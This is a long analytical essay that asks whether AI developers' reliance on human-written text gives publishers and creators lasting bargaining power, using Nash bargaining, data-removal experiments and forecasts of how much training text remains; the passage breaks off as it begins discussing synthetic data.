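# Whether AI companies' reliance on human-written content gives creators lasting bargaining power

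## How AI companies use human writing, and what lasting bargaining power would require

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They learn to produce text by training on human writing, including news stories, books, encyclopedia entries, forum arguments and scientific papers. AI companies copied much of this material from the public web without asking permission. Since 2023, some of them have signed licences with some publishers, and other publishers have sued. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Manhattan will soon consider whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission or payment.

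The legal dispute also raises the commercial question of whether the owners of human writing can make AI companies pay, and keep paying, if the companies cannot do without it. The answer depends largely on what the companies do with the text. They use it in three ways, not all of which require them to keep acquiring more.

### Three ways writing enters an AI product

The first and largest use is pretraining. A developer gathers a very large collection of text and has the model repeatedly predict what comes next in it. After each round of predictions, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right continuation a little more likely. Much of the text comes from public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, observe that volume drives the text's value at this stage.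 Its owners include nearly everyone who has put words online, as well as book authors and publishers.

Once training ends, the model runs without the text it was trained on. The developer keeps its copy and trains the next model on it, so it has to obtain the text only once. In *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content*, Woahn (2026) gives this as his first reason to expect little recurring income from training. He argues that a good dataset serves several generations of models, and that a company that has paid to build one would rather keep using it than buy another. However, the old copy doesn't include anything people have written since it was made.

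After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on much smaller, purpose-picked collections, such as questions with good answers or worked solutions to problems. They pay more for quality here, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note. A developer can license existing text, such as the question-and-answer pairs that Chegg, a homework-help company, sells to AI companies, or it can commission new text. Mercor, a start-up, connects AI companies with experts who produce material to order. Pricing in this trade resembles a consultancy's, with an hourly rate for the expert and a margin for the intermediary. Developers will keep needing such material at least as long as they keep adding skills to their models, but they will need people who can write the next batch, so a newspaper with a fine archive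 may have little to offer them.

The third use, retrieval, happens after training. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. For the first public version of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, that date was in 2021. To answer a question about something that happened this morning, a product has to look it up. It turns the question into one or more searches, fetches pages that seem relevant, and copies passages from them into the text the model processes for that answer. The model then writes a reply using these passages, but its weights don't change. When another user asks about something newer, the product has to fetch again.

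Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or grounding. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against monopoly, says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026) that AI companies at first needed only training data but now need current material as well. The owners who matter most for retrieval are those whose pages change or are ones people want to check against, most obviously news publishers, but also reference sites, forums and academic journals.

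*AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content, Part Two* (Woahn, 2026) argues that retrieval offers publishers better prospects than training, because demand for training text is one-time or infrequent, whereas with retrieval every query creates demand. This is somewhat overstated, since a model answers many questions without looking anything up, and a product can store a page it has already fetched. Retrieval still creates more frequent demand than training does. Woahn therefore favours arrangements such as pay-per-use, in which a publisher earns money each time its text informs an answer. He has a stake in the matter as co-founder of Cashmere, a company that helps publishers sell content to AI applications.

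Others in publishing have reached a similar conclusion. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What Publishing Leaders Say About AI When They're Not on Panels* (2026) treats "Weights vs. Context", the difference between training on text and fetching it to answer a question, as the distinction that matters most, though the industry had spent two years arguing mainly about training. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026), written for the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, notes that AI companies have already trained on the old text, so many negotiations concern access from now on. The law may also come to treat the two uses differently. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has told the Manhattan court that training was likely fair use but that fetching pages and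 reproducing them in answers likely is not.

In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch describes training and retrieval as layers of a single stack and thinks it is a mistake to separate them. A model can use the pages it fetches only if it can already synthesise information and write prose, so publishers who charge only for retrieval are giving away the text used for training. This seems right about where the value comes from, but it is less clear that it helps publishers negotiate, since they can withhold new articles but cannot take back the copies AI companies already have. Radsch argues that each answer activates the training material again and so might infringe copyright again, which would give publishers a legal way around that problem. Courts have not yet ruled on this argument.

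### Who writes and who negotiates

Writers are often not the ones who negotiate with AI companies. A staff reporter's articles normally belong to the newspaper, and academic authors commonly sign their rights over to a journal's publisher. Reddit's terms of service let it sell access to its users' posts, and it has sold that access to Google. Wikipedia's volunteers release their work under a licence that lets anyone copy it on certain conditions, which leaves little to negotiate.

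In bargaining, the owner who matters is whoever can grant or refuse access. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that the pivotal position belongs to the publishers, platforms and data brokers that control large archives of good material. An individual novelist or blogger may own a copyright and still be too small for an AI company to bother contracting with.

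The money also tends to go to the owner of the material rather than the people who made it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that only seven compensated those people. News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and Wiley's researchers received no share. Among the exceptions, Le Monde's journalists get 25% of the revenue from its AI deals, thanks to their union, and HarperCollins splits its fee from Microsoft evenly with the books' authors. The list mixes writing with music, video and satellite images, so it is only a rough guide to how writers fare. Still, it shows that a publisher could have lasting leverage over AI companies while the people who write for it receive none of the proceeds, a distinction that discussions of "creators" tend to miss.

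### From need to lasting payment

The best-known argument that creators have leverage is that AI companies depend on their work. Radsch writes for Brookings that AI systems "depend on a continuous supply of high-quality human content to remain ...". If AI products draw away so many readers that publishers can no longer afford to produce that content, the products get worse too. She concludes that publishers and creators have more bargaining power than they use. The longer study behind her article drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* summarises its findings, including that most publishers and creators receive nothing. Radsch does not predict that the market will reward them if they wait, and she wants legislation, including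 licences with rates set by statute, to make their bargaining power effective.

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, made the case more combatively in a 2026 speech to news executives, *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*. He lists talent, computing power, energy and data as the four ingredients of AI. He says companies pay for the first three but take the data, "not just once during the training process, but countless times every single day".

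His comparison is useful partly because it shows what creators lack. AI companies pay Nvidia for its chips because they need them, but also because Nvidia can withhold the chips until it is paid and customers would struggle to find anything as good elsewhere. Need alone does not make AI companies pay. Karen Rønde, who runs the body that negotiates for almost the entire Danish press, told the Reuters Institute that AI companies do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay for it.

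Getting from need to lasting payment therefore takes several further steps. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. AI products need human-written content.
2. The need continues after the first copy.
3. A given owner's content has no good substitute.
4. The owner can withhold it.
5. The owner can bear refusal for long enough, alone or with others.

Therefore payment will last.

If the second premise fails, the owner sells once and the buyer never returns. If the third fails, the buyer goes to a rival, and if the fourth fails, it takes the text without a deal. The fifth premise is about how long an owner can hold out. An owner who refuses a deal loses the fee and perhaps some readers, and enforcing the refusal can cost much more. Sulzberger puts the Times's spending on its AI lawsuit at over $20 million in two and a half years, which most news organisations could not consider spending.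 David Buttle, a consultant who works with a coalition of British publishers, told the Reuters Institute that the news industry is fragmented and faces a handful of companies with endless resources.

An owner can pass the test for one use of its text and fail it for another. A ten-year-old novel may have been worth having for pretraining, but a developer that already has a copy doesn't need to ask for it again. A newspaper's report from a courtroom this afternoon isn't in anyone's training data, so premise 2 is easy to grant. Premise 3 is harder to grant, because other reporters may have been in the same courtroom.

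An owner's bargaining position, or leverage, is how much better it can do in a negotiation because the buyer would lose something without a deal. Leverage is lasting if payment continues or grows at renewal without a new lawsuit or a new law. This standard is deliberately strict. A contract that is still running is little evidence of lasting leverage, and News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, signed in May 2024, reportedly runs for five years. A renewal at half the price would suggest that the owner's leverage had weakened. A statutory licence of the kind Radsch favours might pay owners for decades, but because the law would require those payments, they would be little evidence of how badly AI companies need the text.

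Whether an AI company keeps paying also depends on what the payment buys. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University, argues in the OpenAI litigation that licences which grant access or avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market for content. His point is about fair use, but it also applies to renewals. A company that paid to end a legal claim has no reason to pay again once the claim is gone, while one that paid for a feed of new articles must decide whether to renew when the term ends.

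### The sceptical reply

Sceptics usually dispute the third premise and seldom deny that AI needs human writing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a September 2024 interview excerpted on downes.ca that creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content". He expected some partnerships where content was really important. He said that if other owners objected, Meta would leave their work out, and he did not think this would change the outcome much.

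OpenAI made a similar argument in January 2024, in a post responding to the Times's lawsuit. It wrote that news as a whole was a "tiny slice" of its training data and that no single source, including the Times, was significant for what its models were meant to learn. Both companies had an obvious interest in talking the price down. Sulzberger points out that the Times was the largest proprietary source in a major dataset used to train many models. That does not fully answer the objection, since the largest of many sources can still be a small part of the total. But OpenAI's claim was chiefly about training. Elsewhere in the post, which AIPressRoom reprinted as *OpenAI and journalism*, the company described its talks with the Times as negotiations over displaying the paper's reporting in ChatGPT in real time, and it called that partnership "high-value".

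Woahn adds a reason to doubt that training text could sell for a high price, even if it were hard to replace. Chinese developers train competitive models on unlicensed material and release many of them openly, which limits what a Western company can afford to pay for licensed text.

In his Nieman Lab prediction for 2025, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor of communication at the University of Copenhagen, counted dozens of deals between technology companies and news publishers, mostly large English-language ones. He expected most of the world's many thousands of other publishers to discover that no technology company wanted to pay them. For one publisher that did have a deal, he put the income at about 1% of revenue. A year later, in the same series, one contributor predicted no meaningful licensing revenue for publishers, while Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, argued that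 a healthy publishing industry is good for AI because it gives the models better information.

Thompson and Zuckerberg could both be right. Thompson, like Radsch, is talking about what AI companies would lose if the whole supply of human writing stopped, while Zuckerberg is talking about what Meta would lose if one contributor withdrew. Zuckerberg's case is closer to most negotiations, because contributors usually negotiate individually.

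## The value of all human writing and the value of one owner's share

Economists have a standard formula for the price two parties will agree on, and it helps explain how AI companies can depend on human writing and still pay most writers nothing. It comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two parties who both gain from a deal divide the gain between them, and each measures its gain against what it would have if the talks failed. For a content licence this gives:

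price = seller's cost + seller's share × (buyer's value with the content − buyer's value without it − seller's cost)

or, in symbols, p = c + s(V₁ − V₀ − c).

The cost, c, is whatever the owner gives up by licensing, such as staff time or subscriptions that lapse because a chatbot now answers the same questions. The share, s, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whatever makes one side the stronger negotiator, such as patience or cash reserves. Nash's original version splits the gain evenly by choosing the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. That price is halfway between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. Suppose a trade magazine's archive would add $100,000 to an AI company's profits, and licensing it would cost the magazine $20,000. The deal creates a gain of $80,000, so an even split sets the price at $60,000. If licensing cost the magazine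 more than $100,000, no price would suit both sides.

V₀, the buyer's value without the content, causes most of the confusion. It describes a company that has failed to sign this one owner but still has everything else, including free collections such as Common Crawl and whatever the owner's competitors have licensed to it, rather than a company with no human writing at all. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that open collections hold down the price of commercial data in this way, and that a dataset's value varies with what the buyer already has. An archive might therefore be worth a lot to a new company but very little to one that already has a large collection.

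The total value of human writing to an AI company is what the company would lose if every owner withdrew their work. The marginal value of one owner's work is what the company would lose if only that owner withdrew. When an owner negotiates alone, the price depends on marginal value, which can be tiny even when total value is enormous.

### One hundred archives

Suppose, as an invented example, that the world's only text is 100 equally good archives, and that one AI company earns 1000·n/(n+10) million dollars from using n of them. The first archive alone is worth about $91 million, ten are worth $500 million, fifty are worth $833 million and all 100 are worth $909 million. Each new archive adds less because it largely repeats what the model has already learned from the earlier ones.

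With 99 archives the company would earn 908.26, so losing one archive would cost it only 0.83. This is each archive's marginal value, and the 100 marginal values sum to about 83, less than a tenth of what the archives are worth together. The company would lose the other 826 only if many owners withdrew at once, so no single owner can threaten it with that loss.

Suppose that licensing costs the owners nothing and that each negotiation ends in an even split. An owner who negotiates separately gets half of 0.83, so all 100 owners together get about 42. If one body negotiated for all of them, a failure would leave the company with nothing, so the gain to be split would be the full 909 and the owners would get about 455. Negotiating together would therefore earn them about eleven times as much, with the same text, buyer and negotiating skill.

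The figure of 42 assumes that the other 99 contracts stand whatever happens in the negotiation at hand, which is somewhat harsh on owners. If everyone can instead renegotiate when one owner walks out, the remaining 99 are slightly harder to replace and can charge slightly more, so the company will pay something to keep the first owner from leaving. Working this through from one archive up to 100 gives the owners about 152 in total, better than 42 but still a third of what a joint deal would bring.

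| How the owners negotiate | Each owner gets | All 100 get |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with the other contracts fixed | 0.42 | 42 |
| Separately, with all contracts reopened if one owner leaves | 1.52 | 152 |
| Jointly | 4.55 | 455 |

Signing first would not help an owner much. The company has no archives at that point, so the first owner might hope for half of 91. But the company knows that 99 similar archives are for sale, so it has no reason to pay as if there were only one.

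Other assumptions in the example make the owners' position look stronger than it is. One is that the company cannot use an archive without a licence and has no old copy of it. If it could simply take the text, V₀ would be nearly as high as V₁, leaving little to split. Another is that licensing is free. If each licence cost its owner 1, the company would stop after about 90 archives, because the next one would add less than it cost to supply. The 90 owners who signed would get barely more than their costs, and the other ten would get nothing, although their writing was just as good. Individual novelists and bloggers are roughly in this position.

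Real archives also differ in size. Suppose one owner holds half of the world's text, equal to 50 archives, and 50 small owners hold the rest. If the large owner leaves, the company's earnings fall from 909 to 833, so the large owner can expect half of the 76 difference, or about 38. That is nearly twice what the 50 small owners would get in total. A large owner therefore earns more per archive than a small one, which gives owners a reason to merge or form coalitions. But 38 is still a small return on half of everything ever written, because the company can earn almost as much with the other half alone.

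The result changes if the archives are complementary, meaning that each is worth more alongside the others. In the extreme case, the product needs all 100 archives, so any owner can eliminate the full value of 909 by refusing. Under the formula, each owner would then get about 455, or some 45,000 in total, which the company cannot pay. In practice, each owner would try to sign last, and the talks might well collapse. An owner can also have leverage because nobody else covers its subject. If customers would pay 20 for answers that only one archive can support, its owner can expect 10, about 24 times what the owner of an ordinary archive would get. A specialist publisher may therefore do better than a larger and more distinguished general one.

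### How other owners' text lowers the price

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model a similar problem, in which people decide whether to sell their personal data to an online platform. The platform pays for data that helps it predict a user's tastes or behaviour. Because people resemble one another, one user's data also improves its predictions about others. This is a data externality, an effect on people who took no part in the sale. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as more users share their data, each additional user's data adds less, and the price each user receives falls or stays the same.

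Their two-user example shows how far the price can fall. Suppose the platform would have to pay 100 to buy data from one user alone. If the two users' tastes are unrelated, it pays each of them 100. If their tastes are perfectly correlated, it pays each about 33, so both users' data together costs less than one user's data would alone. The total stays below 100 whenever the correlation is above roughly 0.85. Neither user would accept 33 if the other refused to sell, but once one has sold, the other has little privacy left to protect.

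The model applies to publishers only by analogy, because they are not guarding secrets. In the paper, the platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and pays each user just enough to make up for the lost privacy. That loss shrinks when other people share, which lowers the seller's cost in the Nash formula. In a content negotiation, the bigger effect is probably on the buyer's side, since competitors' articles reduce what the buyer gains from one more licence. The seller's cost may fall too. A newspaper that refuses to license because it wants readers to visit its own site gains less from refusing once a chatbot can use a competitor's reports to answer the same questions.

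For most scarce inputs, competition among buyers strengthens the seller's bargaining position. A chip that Nvidia sells to Meta is not available to Google, so in a shortage the two companies bid against each other. Data is different because any number of firms can use it at once without using it up, and Jones and Tonetti (2020) build their analysis in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* on this fact. A publisher can sell the same archive to five AI companies at little extra cost, and its income grows with the number of buyers. But the five don't need to outbid one another, because a sale to one takes nothing away from the rest.

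An owner can create scarcity by selling to only one company. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most data licences are non-exclusive, though exclusive ones fetch a higher price. Exclusivity seems unlikely to help an owner whose text has good substitutes, since a company shut out of one archive can license a similar one. Jones and Tonetti note that firms may hoard data if selling it would help a newcomer replace them. A publisher that fears losing its readers to chatbots is in a similar position. In the Nash formula, this fear raises the seller's cost and therefore the lowest price the publisher will accept, but not the text's value to the buyer.

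There are also few large buyers. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly disclosed data deals, for images and other material as well as text. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them, Google in six and Perplexity, an AI search company, in three. Only 16 of the deals had a publicly reported value. An owner negotiating with one of these companies has few other buyers to turn to and little idea of what competing owners accepted, which presumably reduces its share of any gain. Better information would help the owner get a larger share but would do little to raise the marginal value, and in the 100-archive example an owner who captured all of that value would still earn only 0.83.

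### Training with and without the text

The invented curve may be too flat or too steep, and the parties to a real negotiation don't know its shape either. Another difficulty, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, is that a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and can then copy it. Researchers have tried to estimate the curve by comparing a model trained on all the text with one trained after some of it was left out.

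In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how removing websites that opt out of AI training affects a model. Sites usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers, the programs that automatically copy web pages, which pages they may visit. The researchers, at two Swiss universities, started with a large public collection of educational web pages. They removed every site that had barred AI crawlers by January 2025, including the BBC, The New York Times and WebMD. The removals amounted to 8% of the text. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the rest. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

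Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8. The researchers trained a third model after also removing 1,158 news publishers, which cut the text by about another 4%, and it averaged 42.6. Removing the news also didn't hurt the models on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where news might be expected to matter most.

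Fan and colleagues attribute this to republication and to other sources that carry the same facts. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of fifty words with something on the Times's website. After the researchers removed the Times and every other site that opted out, 0.267% still did, often because blogs and other sites had republished the articles.

This result is discouraging for publishers because it concerns a large bloc of owners, not just one. But the tests were noisy. On one of the ten, the model trained on less text scored 5.3 points higher, which is hard to attribute to the missing text. In the 100-archive example, losing eight archives would reduce the buyer's earnings by less than 1%, and an experiment like this one would probably miss an effect that small.

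The models were also very small. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from Times articles, so guessing would get 25% right. The model trained on everything got 28.9%, and the model trained without the opted-out sites got 27.5%. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, got 89.8%. Models that retain so little of their training text can't show much about what a large model would lose without those sites, and the researchers say that larger models memorise more.

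The models trained without the opted-out sites did worse in some narrower areas, such as facts from tables and lists, and resisting false statements written to mislead them. In a second experiment, the researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked sites from a particular field. Adding the medical sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public-health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding the news sites did not help with questions based on Reuters articles, but the medical sites supplied about ten times as much text, so volume may explain part of the difference. In a shorter version of the experiment, the biomedical score fell slightly. The medical result fits the idea that specialists are harder to replace, but it needs repeating with larger models.

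A Norwegian experiment was more favorable to publishers. Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained 17 models of 7 billion weights each. One model learned from 40 billion words that excluded publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, and another learned from 82 billion words that included them. Both trained for the same number of steps, and the second did 6.73% better on average across 28 Norwegian-language tasks. Some of that gain may have come from foreign-language text, which the researchers also added to keep the mix of languages constant.

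To compare types of writing, the researchers gave the first model 10,000 extra training steps on one type at a time. Newspapers improved its results by 6.37% and non-fiction books by 3.22%, while fiction made them 1.40% worse. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of newspapers and non-fiction, since the original model had no extra steps. The tasks also tested little of what a model would learn from novels, and the model trained on fiction did produce more varied prose.

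Newspapers and non-fiction together improved the results by 6.52%, only about 0.15 percentage points more than newspapers alone. Non-fiction alone improved them by 3.22%, so it was worth much less to a developer that already had newspapers than to one that had none. The combined run had no more training steps than the separate ones, and differences this small may be noise, but Acemoglu and colleagues' theory would predict this pattern.

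The Norwegian advantage also shrank when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Adding the larger collection instead of the smaller one then made very little difference. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on so much text gains little from more, or that Mistral's training data already contained similar material. Most developers are in a similar position, as they rarely start with nothing.

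After seeing the results, some rights-holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers. The researchers removed about a billion words, trained replacement models and found that they performed about as well as the originals. The experiment as a whole suggests that Norwegian publishers' combined text is valuable, at least for a model built from scratch in a language with relatively little text. It did not test what any one newspaper contributes.

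In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on copies of their books from pirate libraries. According to Futurism's *Book Worms*, which draws on Vanity Fair's reporting, an expert witness for Meta said that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, no different from noise. Meta argued that none of the authors' works had economic value "individually, as training data".

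The 0.06% figure is best read as a limit on what the test could detect, because if every book added that much, 10,000 books would add 600%. General benchmarks also don't measure everything customers pay for, such as a model's knowledge of a particular author. Even a very small share of a very large business can be valuable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025) cites Meta's estimate that its revenue from generative AI will be at least $460 billion over ten years. If a publisher's whole catalogue accounted for one ten-thousandth of that revenue, its share would be $46 million.

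The same order, which went in Meta's favour, describes how much the company wanted books as a class. Books are long, consistent and well written, which helps a model handle long passages of text. One employee said it was "really important" to get them as soon as possible, and Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The licensing talks were difficult, partly because individual authors usually held the rights and no organisation could license them collectively. Meta could therefore value books collectively at many millions of dollars while placing no value on any single book.

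### OpenAI's two statements

OpenAI has made both kinds of claim about its training data. In evidence to a UK House of Lords committee, reported in January 2024, it said that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. That same month at the World Economic Forum in Davos, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that no one training source made much difference to the company. The statements are compatible because the first is about total value and the second is about marginal value, though critics have treated them as a contradiction. Both hold in the 100-archive example, where a company with no archives earns nothing but one with 99 earns almost as much as one with 100.

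Both statements also suited OpenAI, which is a reason to check them. The first was useful because the company was asking legislators not to restrict training, and the second because The New York Times had just sued it. The experiments broadly support Altman's claim for general-purpose training. They support it less well for specialist subjects and smaller languages, and they don't test retrieval.

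The House of Lords statement is weaker support for publishers than it sounds. OpenAI reasoned that copyright covers nearly everything people write, including blog posts, forum comments and scraps of code. Most of that writing does not belong to publishers. Most of the pages that Fan and colleagues kept after removing the opted-out sites were presumably still under copyright, but their owners had not barred the crawlers. A developer could therefore need copyrighted writing and still do without the work of owners who want to be paid.

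In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the Manhattan litigation, OpenAI says it collected a wide variety of text from across the internet and did not target news or any other category, because it wanted models that could do many different things. A developer with that aim can get the variety it needs from many different combinations of owners.

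## Whether training needs a continuing supply of human writing

An AI company that trained a model on a newspaper's archive last year can train its next model on the same copy. The second premise therefore holds for training only if the company also needs text it doesn't have yet. This section distinguishes the stock of writing that developers have already copied from the flow of writing that people will produce from now on.

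An owner who blocks crawlers today may be able to withhold new work, but not work that has already been copied. Developers keep their own copies, and so do public archives such as Common Crawl, which covers more than 250 billion pages. Older models have also been trained on the text, and newer models are trained partly on their output. A court could order a company to destroy a dataset, and a licence could require deletion when it expires, but the owner would struggle to confirm that every copy was gone. Without such an order or licence term, the developer keeps a publisher's old archive even if the publisher refuses to renew. In the Nash formula, that archive counts towards V₀, what the buyer has without a deal.

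Two common arguments for creators' lasting leverage over training have some merit, but they help publishers less than one might expect. The first is that developers are running out of text, and the second is that models get worse when they are trained on text generated by other models.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision moved the date to about 2028.

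Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on an average page. At around four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this is junk or duplication, and they judge from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making a model much worse. They then scale the remainder up, because developers can train on the same text several times, and reach an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

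On the demand side, the largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. A developer also needs enough computing power to process the text, so the team averaged this trend with a projection based on computing power. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and a developer gets the most from a fixed budget with roughly 20 tokens per weight. Together these give

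D = √(20C / 6),

where D is the number of tokens and C the number of operations. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected a run of that size in 2028, and gave an 80% chance that developers would reach this point between 2026 and 2032. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. If they overdid it fivefold, the date would come forward to 2027.

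The team abandoned its earlier forecast because other researchers had shown that a developer could train on the same text several times without much loss, and that well-filtered web pages could beat curated collections of books and papers. The filtering result is bad for prestigious publishers. It raised the estimated supply of good text fivefold by adding ordinary web pages, which suggests that filtering can replace much of the editing publishers do, at least for general training.

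Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, still estimates the stock of public text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. It also still finds that the largest training runs could use all of that text before 2030, but it no longer treats this as a likely obstacle. Images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, although it is unclear how much training on them would improve a model's other abilities. Models can also generate training text.

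The trend behind the forecast has weakened. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each of OpenAI's main GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much computing power as the one before, but GPT-5, released in 2025, did not. Had it followed the trend, its pretraining would have taken 10²⁷ operations. By the formula above, that would have required about 58 trillion tokens, only a fifth of the estimated stock. Other things being equal, the stock will last longer if pretraining grows more slowly, but run out sooner if developers train small models on large amounts of text. Several leading developers don't disclose the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to using up the stock.

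O'Brien (2024), reporting Epoch's 2024 estimate for the Associated Press in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, wrote that AI systems "could soon run out of what keeps making them smarter". Developers run out of text by using it, so the owners of the used text gain nothing from the shortage. The owners of text that no crawler has reached, such as undigitised books, closed archives or a company's internal records, do gain. They may get a good price, but probably only once, because the buyer then keeps the text.

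The amount of new text added each year is also small compared with the amount that already exists. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples. Three per cent of the indexed web is about 15 trillion tokens. Perhaps 3 trillion of those would survive filtering, a fifth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. That growth rate is uncertain, since Villalobos and colleagues allow for anything between zero and 10%, and it leaves out new pages that replace vanished ones. Still, a developer that lost a year of the world's new writing would lose only a few per cent of its text by volume, and no publisher owns more than a small fraction of that new writing.

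### Training on the same text again

A developer short of text can train a model on the same collection more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch. Repetition eventually stops helping because the model begins to memorise particular documents and gets worse at predicting new ones.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out when this happens. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights made four passes through 44 billion tokens, while another of the same size made a single pass through 178 billion different tokens. The model with the repeated text had only 0.5% higher loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Gains continued up to about 16 passes and then faded quickly. The researchers summarised their results with the formula

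D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the amount of different text, R the number of extra passes, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would have done as much good. They estimated R\* at about 15. Four passes through a trillion tokens are then worth 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 trillion. Even endless repetition would never be worth more than 16 trillion.

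Newer work finds less value in heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten passes when it had 300. The 2023 formula from Muennighoff and colleagues would put this point at about 25 passes. Kim and colleagues point out that most of the failed runs were left out when that formula was fitted, which may explain part of the difference. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text, which the older formula doesn't allow for.

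The models in Chai and Xiong's main experiment had at most 361 million weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. In a separate set of runs with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 to four as the models grew from 127 million to 2 billion weights. A very large model with little text may therefore benefit from only a few repeats. But repetition could still greatly reduce the amount of text needed. If repeats are worth half as much as fresh text, ten passes are worth 5.5 times the original collection, and five passes are worth three times. This is close to what Epoch had assumed.

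If a second pass through the same text is worth 90% as much as fresh text, a developer that has trained on the web once can gain as much from repeating it as from adding new text equal to 90% of the web. At 3% growth a year, people would need more than twenty years to write that much. This comparison covers only volume, and repeating old text can't teach a model about new events such as this year's election.

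Developers can also extract more from each pass through their text. Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, studied how best to train a model with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of text. They penalised large weights about 30 times more heavily than usual, which discouraged memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that an ordinary method would need about five times as much text to match the result. A single smaller model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. In another experiment, models that made repeated passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat one trained in the usual way on 73 billion. The 200-million-token collection was tiny, and the fivefold figure involves extrapolating to infinitely large models, so a commercial developer might see a smaller gain. *Diffusion Beats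 Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that another design, the diffusion language model, performs better when text is scarce.

Extracting more from old text takes computing power, and an archive would be attractive if it cost less than that computing. But a developer won't pay more for general-purpose new text than it would spend to get more from old text. That limit falls whenever chips get cheaper or training methods improve, and publishers have no influence over either.

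### Text written by models

Synthetic data is another way for developers to get more training text out of existing human writing. In the simplest method, rephrasing, a model rewrites a web page, perhaps as a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers, and the next model trains on both versions. A developer can also have a model write textbook chapters and exercises from scratch.

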